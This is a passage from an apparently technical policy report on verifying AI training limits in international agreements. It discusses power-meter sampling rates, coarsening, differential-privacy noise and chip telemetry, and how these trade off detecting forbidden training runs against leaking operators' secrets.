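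The European Union requires electricity data at a resolution of at least 15 minutes, as Radovanovic and colleagues note, but its rule sets no maximum level of detail. The electricity market needs 15-minute data to settle differences between the power that suppliers bought and the power their customers used. Data protection law limits who may use the readings and for what purpose. When Giaconi and colleagues wrote their review, British meters sent the supplier a reading only every 30 minutes, while a display inside the home could update every 10 seconds.

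### Where the comparison with a data center fails

A household has some privacy because its many appliances switch on and off for unrelated reasons. A data center contains thousands of identical chips, so a rival can learn little about which ones are working from the size of a change in power. But one training run may use most of the building's power, so the rival hardly needs to separate it from anything else. The noise needed to hide one home among a thousand can be small relative to their combined reading, but hiding such a run would take noise about as large as the entire reading.

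Events in a data center also last much longer than in a home. By Eibl and Engel's rule, the start and end of a 60-day training run would become harder to detect only when readings were more than 30 days apart.

However, the accuracy rates from household studies probably overstate how accurately a rival could infer the details of a run. Greveler and colleagues had the films, and Radovanovic and colleagues had survey answers from the same kind of household. A rival has nothing comparable for an unreleased model and may never find out whether its conclusions were right.

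Household designs often assume an opponent that wants to learn private information but follows the agreed procedure, such as the utility Molina-Markham and colleagues describe. A rival state may break the rules and reanalyze old readings, so treaty designers have even more reason than utilities to measure information leakage the way Sankar and colleagues do.

The most important difference between household metering and treaty verification is what the meter's reader needs to know. A utility needs to know how much electricity a home used and when it drew it from the grid, but not what the electricity was for, so a household battery can protect privacy and leave the bill correct. A treaty verifier may need to know what kind of work the electricity powered, and the operator may have a forbidden training run to hide. A battery that flattens the load could conceal that run along with legitimate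 secrets. It would interfere less with an agreement that only limits total energy, because the battery must draw from the grid everything it later supplies, plus its losses.

The household research considers dishonest customers, since people can pay less by tampering with their meters. Researchers designed the zero-knowledge billing scheme with such customers in mind, and the idea could extend to any treaty question that a computer can answer from meter readings. The scheme's main limitation would still apply, because the proof shows that an answer follows from the recorded readings but can't show that all the electricity went through the meter.

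## Coarser measurements and the trade-off between verification and leakage

States had to balance verification against secrecy in weapons agreements long before anyone proposed metering data centers. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that this balance is the main obstacle to arms control. An inspected state must reveal enough for the other side to notice cheating, but not so much that the other side gains a dangerous military advantage.

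In their mathematical model, openness is the chance *q* that the monitoring state detects a secret attempt to arm. An agreement with inspections can work only if

$$q_{\min} \le q_{\max}.$$

Openness must be high enough to deter cheating but low enough that the monitoring state would still rather keep the agreement than exploit what it has learned. If inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, the two states could always find an agreement that both preferred to an arms race, however tempting it was to cheat.

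The gap between the two limits depends on the weapon and on what other secrets are in the same place. Inspectors could check a ban on producing fissile material by visiting a few large plants that work slowly. A ban on turning existing material into weapons would be harder to check, because that work is small-scale, quick and easy to pass off as conventional explosives testing. Inspectors would have to visit many military bases, where they would also see much that is unrelated to the ban.

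Coe and Vaynman find the same problem in several historical cases. Iraq had suspended its weapons programs by 1996 but still obstructed the most intrusive inspections, because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, the great powers managed to limit large warships, which they could count through espionage, but not armies or air forces. Vaynman's later book argues that political upheaval within a state, such as a change of leader, can also make agreements possible, according to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"* (2026).

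In some ways, a large AI training run resembles fissile production, since it occupies thousands of chips at a few large sites for months. But the operator's secrets are on those same chips, and three of the model's assumptions fit AI badly:

- In the model, everyone learns at once when a state succeeds in arming. A state that secretly trained a powerful AI model could keep it hidden.
- Monitoring in the model never produces false alarms. The power detector that Kimpson and colleagues designed would produce about three a day at a compliant site.
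- The inspected state can recover its security by ending the inspections. A rival that has learned a training method still knows it after the inspectors leave.

All three differences make an AI agreement harder than the model suggests, but a fourth makes it easier. The model treats openness as a single quantity, so better detection never reduces exposure. But in a power record, the pattern from an AI model's layers repeats much faster than the pattern from training steps, and neither affects the total energy. An agreement can therefore remove some of the information and keep the rest.

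### Coarsening in time, space and output

Coarsening means deliberately reducing the detail of a measurement. An agreement can coarsen measurements in time by sampling less often, averaging readings over longer windows, recording only occasional samples, or delaying the release of the data. It can coarsen them in space by metering a rack, a hall or several sites together instead of each chip. It can also coarsen the output by giving the verifier a total or a yes-or-no answer instead of the full record.

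These methods protect different secrets. A delay removes no information, so it helps only with secrets that lose their value quickly, such as the timing of a release. It also slows verification, because with a three-month delay, a 90-day training run would end before the verifier saw the first reading.

Combining power readings from several sites hides the location of an event better than the event itself. If four sites draw 100 megawatts each and a 60-megawatt run ends at one of them, the total falls from 400 to 340 megawatts. A rival can tell that a large job has stopped, but not at which site. The verifier can't identify the site either, so a combined total could be used to check compliance with a national energy limit but not with a rule about a particular building.

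It also matters where the coarsening happens. Software that averages a fast recording leaves the original readings for someone to steal. A physical filter in front of the recorder prevents the meter from capturing the fast detail at all. The simplest kind, a resistor and a capacitor, reduces a wave of frequency *f* to

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+(f/f_c)^2}}$$

of its original size, where *f*꜀ is the filter's cutoff frequency. With a cutoff of 1.7 Hz, two such filters in a row leave 74 percent of a 1 Hz wave but only 0.06 percent of a 70 Hz wave, the rate at which layers repeated in the earlier Llama example. Both sides can inspect a circuit this simple much more easily than they can inspect software.

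### How slow a meter can be and still detect training

A half-second window leaves 64 percent of the amplitude of a 1 Hz wave, since the averaging formula given earlier, |sin(π*f*τ)/(π*f*τ)|, becomes sin(π/2)/(π/2). A one-second window leaves nothing, because each reading covers one full cycle and the high and low parts cancel. The table applies the formula to several training cadences and to the layers.

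| Window | 0.17 Hz (six-second steps) | 0.5 Hz | 1 Hz | 1.5 Hz | Layers near 70 Hz |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 seconds | 100% | 100% | 98% | 96% | At most 4.5% |
| 0.5 seconds | 99% | 90% | 64% | 30% | At most 0.9% |
| 1 second | 95% | 64% | 0% | 21% | At most 0.5% |
| 2 seconds | 83% | 0% | 0% | 0% | At most 0.2% |

A half-second window preserves most of a 1 Hz training cadence and almost none of the signal from individual layers, so it suits a verifier that only wants to know whether a large run is under way. The table also shows that a window chosen to hide a 1 Hz cadence does little to hide six-second steps. A six-second window would remove a cycle of exactly six seconds, but steps vary in length. Averaging over a minute leaves at most about 3 percent of any cycle that lasts six seconds or less.

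Kimpson and colleagues tested how coarse a facility meter could be before their detector failed. They simulated 200 five-minute records with a large training run and 200 without one, and allowed false alarms in 1 percent of the records without a run.

| Readings per second | Averaging window | Training runs detected |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 5, 10 or 20 | None | Nearly 100% |
| 1 | None | 33% |
| 0.5 | None | No better than chance |
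| 20 | 0.5 seconds | 94% |
| 20 | 1 second | 32% |

Detection also depends on the training signal reaching the meter. The detection rate fell to between 45 and 63 percent when the simulated electrical equipment removed at least 90 percent of the power swing at around 1.0 to 1.2 Hz.

Many of the simulated runs produced waves faster than 1 Hz, the limit for a meter that takes two readings per second. The detector still found them because aliasing made them appear as slower waves within the range it searched. A meter with a sharp anti-aliasing filter would remove those waves, so it would need about 3.4 readings per second to detect these runs.

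An operator might prefer the meter without that filter. At two readings per second, cadences of 0.8 and 1.2 Hz both appear as 0.8 Hz. The verifier doesn't need to know which is correct, because either indicates a large run. A rival who used the cadence to estimate the product of the model's size and its batch size could be wrong by a factor of 1.5. Taking two readings per second instead of ten barely reduces detection and can hide up to one bit of information about the cadence.

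At one reading per second, the detector found 33 percent of the runs, but a rival who searched lower frequencies might find many of the others. At that rate, cadences from 0.7 to 1.3 Hz appear below 0.3 Hz, where the detector did not look. These cadences make up 60 percent of the range that Kimpson and colleagues simulated, which probably explains most of the misses. Averaging over one second gives more reliable protection because it weakens the wave itself.

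The verifier could also read the meter only a small fraction of the time. Ten five-minute recordings at random moments in a month would cover 0.1 percent of it. In the simulation, an undisguised run that lasted all month would trigger an alarm in nearly all ten. If false alarms are independent, the chance of five or more false alarms in ten recordings is less than one in ten million. A rival with the same recordings would miss most short failures and could not tell exactly when the run started.

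By contrast, when Gargiulo and Kulp thinned the data from their chip probe 256-fold, to about 38,000 readings per second, accuracy fell only from 96.6 to 94.6 percent. Accuracy did not fall steadily with the rate, since it was lower, at 92.1 percent, with about 76,000 readings per second. But even their slowest rate was 19,000 times the minimum that Kimpson and colleagues found.

The probe also relies on different signals because it cannot directly record anything as slow as the training cadence. The phases of training differed most clearly below 200 Hz, which suggests that about 400 readings per second might be enough to recognize them, although Gargiulo and Kulp did not test rates that low. That rate would still capture layers that repeat 70 times per second, so keeping fewer readings from a chip probe saves storage but does little to hide the model's depth.

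### What each level of detail reveals

The table assumes that a rival receives the readings themselves. The entries for chips and racks combine test results with rough judgments about what the same methods would reveal in a large data center.

| Readings | Treaty question they help answer | Secrets they may expose |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million per second, one chip | Is the chip training, running a finished model or doing other work? | Order, number and duration of layers |
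| 38,000 per second, one chip | The same question, with slightly lower accuracy | Much the same; Maia and colleagues recovered layer sequences at a similar rate |
| 1,000 per second, one chip | Probably the same question | Number of layers, and rough widths if each lasts several milliseconds |
| 7 per second, one chip | Does the power match one of a few declared models? | Which known model is running |
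| 10 per second, one rack | Which racks are training? | Training cadence, and possibly how the developer divides the model among racks |
| 2 per second, one hall | Is a large training run under way? | Training cadence, changes in batch size, interruptions |
| One-minute averages, one hall | Are the chips busy? | Failures, restarts and evaluations |
| Hourly averages, one site | Has the site been busy for weeks? | Start and end of long runs, unusually busy nights |
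| Monthly total, one site | Did the site use enough energy for a forbidden run? | Scale of the developer's work, and an input to efficiency estimates |

Most of the architectural detail disappears as the sampling rate drops from 1,000 to 10 readings per second. Averaging over a minute usually hides the training cadence, but the schedule of long runs stays visible until the averages cover weeks. Total energy use can be measured at every resolution.

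This order favors agreements that limit the amount of computation, because they can be verified without the readings that expose a model's design. They still require some estimate of total computation, which a rival would also use to estimate the developer's algorithmic efficiency.

### What an energy total can verify

A monthly energy total can help verify a limit on training. Suppose an agreement forbids training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations. At the earlier figures of 500 trillion operations per second and 1.6 kilowatts for each H100, a run at the limit would use about 89 gigawatt-hours. A 100-megawatt site would take 37 days to use that much.

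An operator could do the same number of operations with less energy. If the chips ran constantly at their 8-bit peak, they would do about four times as many operations for the same power, and the run would use about 22 gigawatt-hours. A site of H100s that used 15 gigawatt-hours in a year could not have completed the run. Monthly energy totals would be enough to show this, so the verifier would have no reason to install a meter that takes readings more often.

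A 100-megawatt site running all year would use 876 gigawatt-hours. Its totals would show only that it used enough energy for about ten such runs, not whether it did any. The agreement could use faster meters only at sites of this size and monthly readings at smaller ones. Newer chips use less energy per operation, so negotiators would have to lower the threshold as operators replaced their hardware.

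Faster power readings wouldn't necessarily improve the estimate of total computation. Kimpson and colleagues found that other information could narrow the estimate much more, especially if the verifier could rerun the declared work and measure its energy use. This check works well only if the verifier knows the clock speed of the operator's chips, which Kimpson and colleagues suggest an antenna beside the rack might reveal. But Xiao and colleagues used an antenna to reconstruct model architectures, so the operator would have good reason to demand a receiver that reports only the clock speed and stores nothing else.

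An agreement can protect the total by coarsening the output. Imagine that a rival considers 16 ranges of annual energy use equally likely, and that the treaty limit falls at the top of the twelfth. Learning the correct range would give the rival 4 bits of information. Learning only that the site was below the limit would leave 12 possibilities, for a gain of

$$\log_2 16 - \log_2 12 \approx 0.42 \text{ bits}.$$

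The verifier still gets the answer it needs, but the limit has to stay fixed. A rival that could choose a new limit for each question could identify the range from only four answers.

If the agreement does release energy totals, the length of the reporting period mainly affects how much they reveal about the schedule of large runs. In the earlier estimate, the energy record alone leaked about 0.2 bits of information about algorithmic efficiency, and adding the start and end dates of large runs raised the leak to about one bit. Monthly totals would make those dates much less precise without weakening the energy check, though they would still show roughly when a run of several months began.

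### Adding noise to the total

Random noise can hide small activities while leaving large ones visible. Differential privacy sets the amount of noise by limiting how much any one activity can change the probability of a published result. In this example, the noise must hide a run of 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the treaty limit. At the same energy per operation, this run uses about 8.9 gigawatt-hours (*D* below).

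The Laplace mechanism adds noise with a scale of *D*/ε. With the privacy parameter ε set to 1, the scale is *D* and the standard deviation is √2 × *D*, or about 12.6 gigawatt-hours. Any published total is then at most *e* (about 2.7) times as likely with the small run as without it. A rival who thought there was a 50 percent chance of such a run could be at most 73 percent sure of it after seeing the total.

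A run at the treaty limit uses 10*D*. If the verifier knows the site's other consumption, it can subtract that and raise an alarm when the remaining total exceeds 5*D*. It misses the large run if the noise is below −5*D*, and raises a false alarm if there is no run but the noise is above 5*D*. Both have the same probability:

$$\frac{1}{2}e^{-5D/D} = \frac{1}{2}e^{-5} \approx 0.34\%.$$

So the verifier can reliably tell a run at the limit from no run, while the small run stays fairly well hidden. Detection would be harder at real sites because their ordinary consumption changes. If the verifier's estimate of that consumption could be wrong by 2*D*, the chance of an error could rise to ½*e*⁻³, or 2.5 percent.

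The same noise can't hide the large run from a rival, because the run can change the probability of a published total by a factor of up to *e*¹⁰, or about 22,000. Hiding the large run as thoroughly as the small one would require noise with a scale of 10*D*, and the verifier would then have miss and false-alarm rates of about 30 percent each. This exposure matters only if the treaty allows large runs and the developer wants to keep their timing secret.

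As with household meters, repeated reports use up the protection. Suppose an operator wants to hide an activity that adds up to *D* to every monthly total. At an ε of 1 per report, the combined ε after a year is 12, which allows the activity to change the probabilities by a factor of more than 160,000. To keep ε at 1 for the whole year, each monthly report could spend only a twelfth of it and would need noise with a scale of 12*D*. For a 10*D* run in a single month, the chance of an error would rise to

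$$\frac{1}{2}e^{-5/12} \approx 33\%.$$

A single annual report could use the entire budget. If an activity added at most *D* over the year, noise with a scale of *D* would protect it, and the verifier would again make errors only 0.34 percent of the time. But the verifier might not learn about a violation for most of a year.

Reporting the same annual total every week with fresh noise each time would be even worse for the operator. A rival could average the 52 reports and reduce the standard deviation of the noise to about 0.2*D*, which would make the small run easy to see. The agreement would have to limit each total to a single publication.

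A computer that both sides trust could generate the noise by adding random numbers that neither side knows. An operator who chose the noise could pick a number that hid a violation, and a verifier who chose it could subtract it.

### The dispute over chip telemetry

At one reading per second, most power meters cannot follow the training cadence, but a chip's own telemetry contains other clues. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, recorded nine measurements every second from nine models of Nvidia GPU. These included power, temperature, clock speeds, memory in use, and the amount of data entering and leaving the chip. Over 1,404 runs, their program distinguished training from other work with 98.2 percent accuracy. Five seconds of data gave nearly the same result as 30.

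Rahman and Tajdari call this telemetry "privacy-preserving" because it gives the verifier no access to the model's weights, training data or settings. The record itself contains none of this information, but they did not test what else someone could infer from it, and other evidence suggests that the description is too strong.

In *Energon*, Chaudhuri and colleagues recognized families of language models from only two of the same quantities, power and temperature. Slowing their seven readings per second to one might not protect the operator. With the 10-watt scatter assumed earlier, two minutes of readings at one per second would give the average power to within about 0.9 watts. Two hours of readings at one per minute would be equally precise, as long as the chip kept doing the same work.

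The memory figure is another clue to a model's size. If a chip running a trained model reports 30 gigabytes in use, it is holding at most 15 billion parameters at 16 bits each. The clue is weaker if the serving software reserves most of the memory in advance, or if the model uses a smaller number format. But removing the figure to protect the operator could make training harder for the verifier to recognize, because Rahman and Tajdari's program uses the growth in memory use over the first 30 seconds and the time it takes to level off.

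Telemetry may also reveal how a developer divides its work. Rahman and Tajdari report that their program learned to recognize the traffic of fully sharded training. A developer might not consider this a serious secret, but it shows that the record can reveal more than whether training took place.

The evidence for identifying models is limited too, since Chaudhuri and colleagues chose only from a short list of models. A fair test would use Rahman and Tajdari's recordings to train a second program that tries to name the model or estimate its size. Until someone runs this test, negotiators could call the telemetry "content-free" but shouldn't assume that it keeps the model's identity private.

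Averaged readings would still leak information about the model, because average power and memory use are among the most informative figures. It would be better to give the verifier only the program's conclusion. That requires a secure place to run the program and protection against false readings from the operator.

### Detailed readings inside a trusted computer

The meter can still sample at a high rate if its readings go only to a computer that both sides trust, such as one of the trusted clusters that Baker and colleagues propose. If that computer deleted each recording after releasing the result, the rival would have no raw data to reanalyze later.

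The probe that Gargiulo and Kulp used shows how much data the computer could withhold. A five-second recording contains about 50 million readings, or 800 million bits if each takes 16. Their program reduces this to 30 numbers, or about 480 bits, before classifying what the chip is doing. The classification carries at most 1.6 bits. Releasing the 30 numbers could still leak information. One of them estimates how often the signal repeats, which could reveal the training cadence. Others describe the signal's strength in different frequency ranges and might help identify a known model.

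Some treaty questions require this approach. Baker and colleagues consider workload classification too coarse to verify rules about specific kinds of AI development. To check a rule that permits one kind of training and forbids another, the computer might have to compare the power record with a rerun of the declared work. A monthly total isn't detailed enough for that comparison, however accurate the meter is.

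But a trusted computer also concentrates the risk. A rival that breaks into it may get detailed recordings, and possibly model weights if the computer also reruns training, whereas stealing the records of a monthly meter yields only twelve numbers a year. Each side would have to trust the hardware, the program and the physical security of the room.

An agreement could start with coarse meters because they need much less trust. A physical filter can remove the fast detail even if the software behind it is faulty, and a monthly total can clear a small site without any analysis of its workload. For larger sites, a filtered meter could supply a few short recordings to the trusted computer, which would report whether it had found signs of training. Anyone who broke in would find only those short, coarse recordings instead of months of detailed ones.
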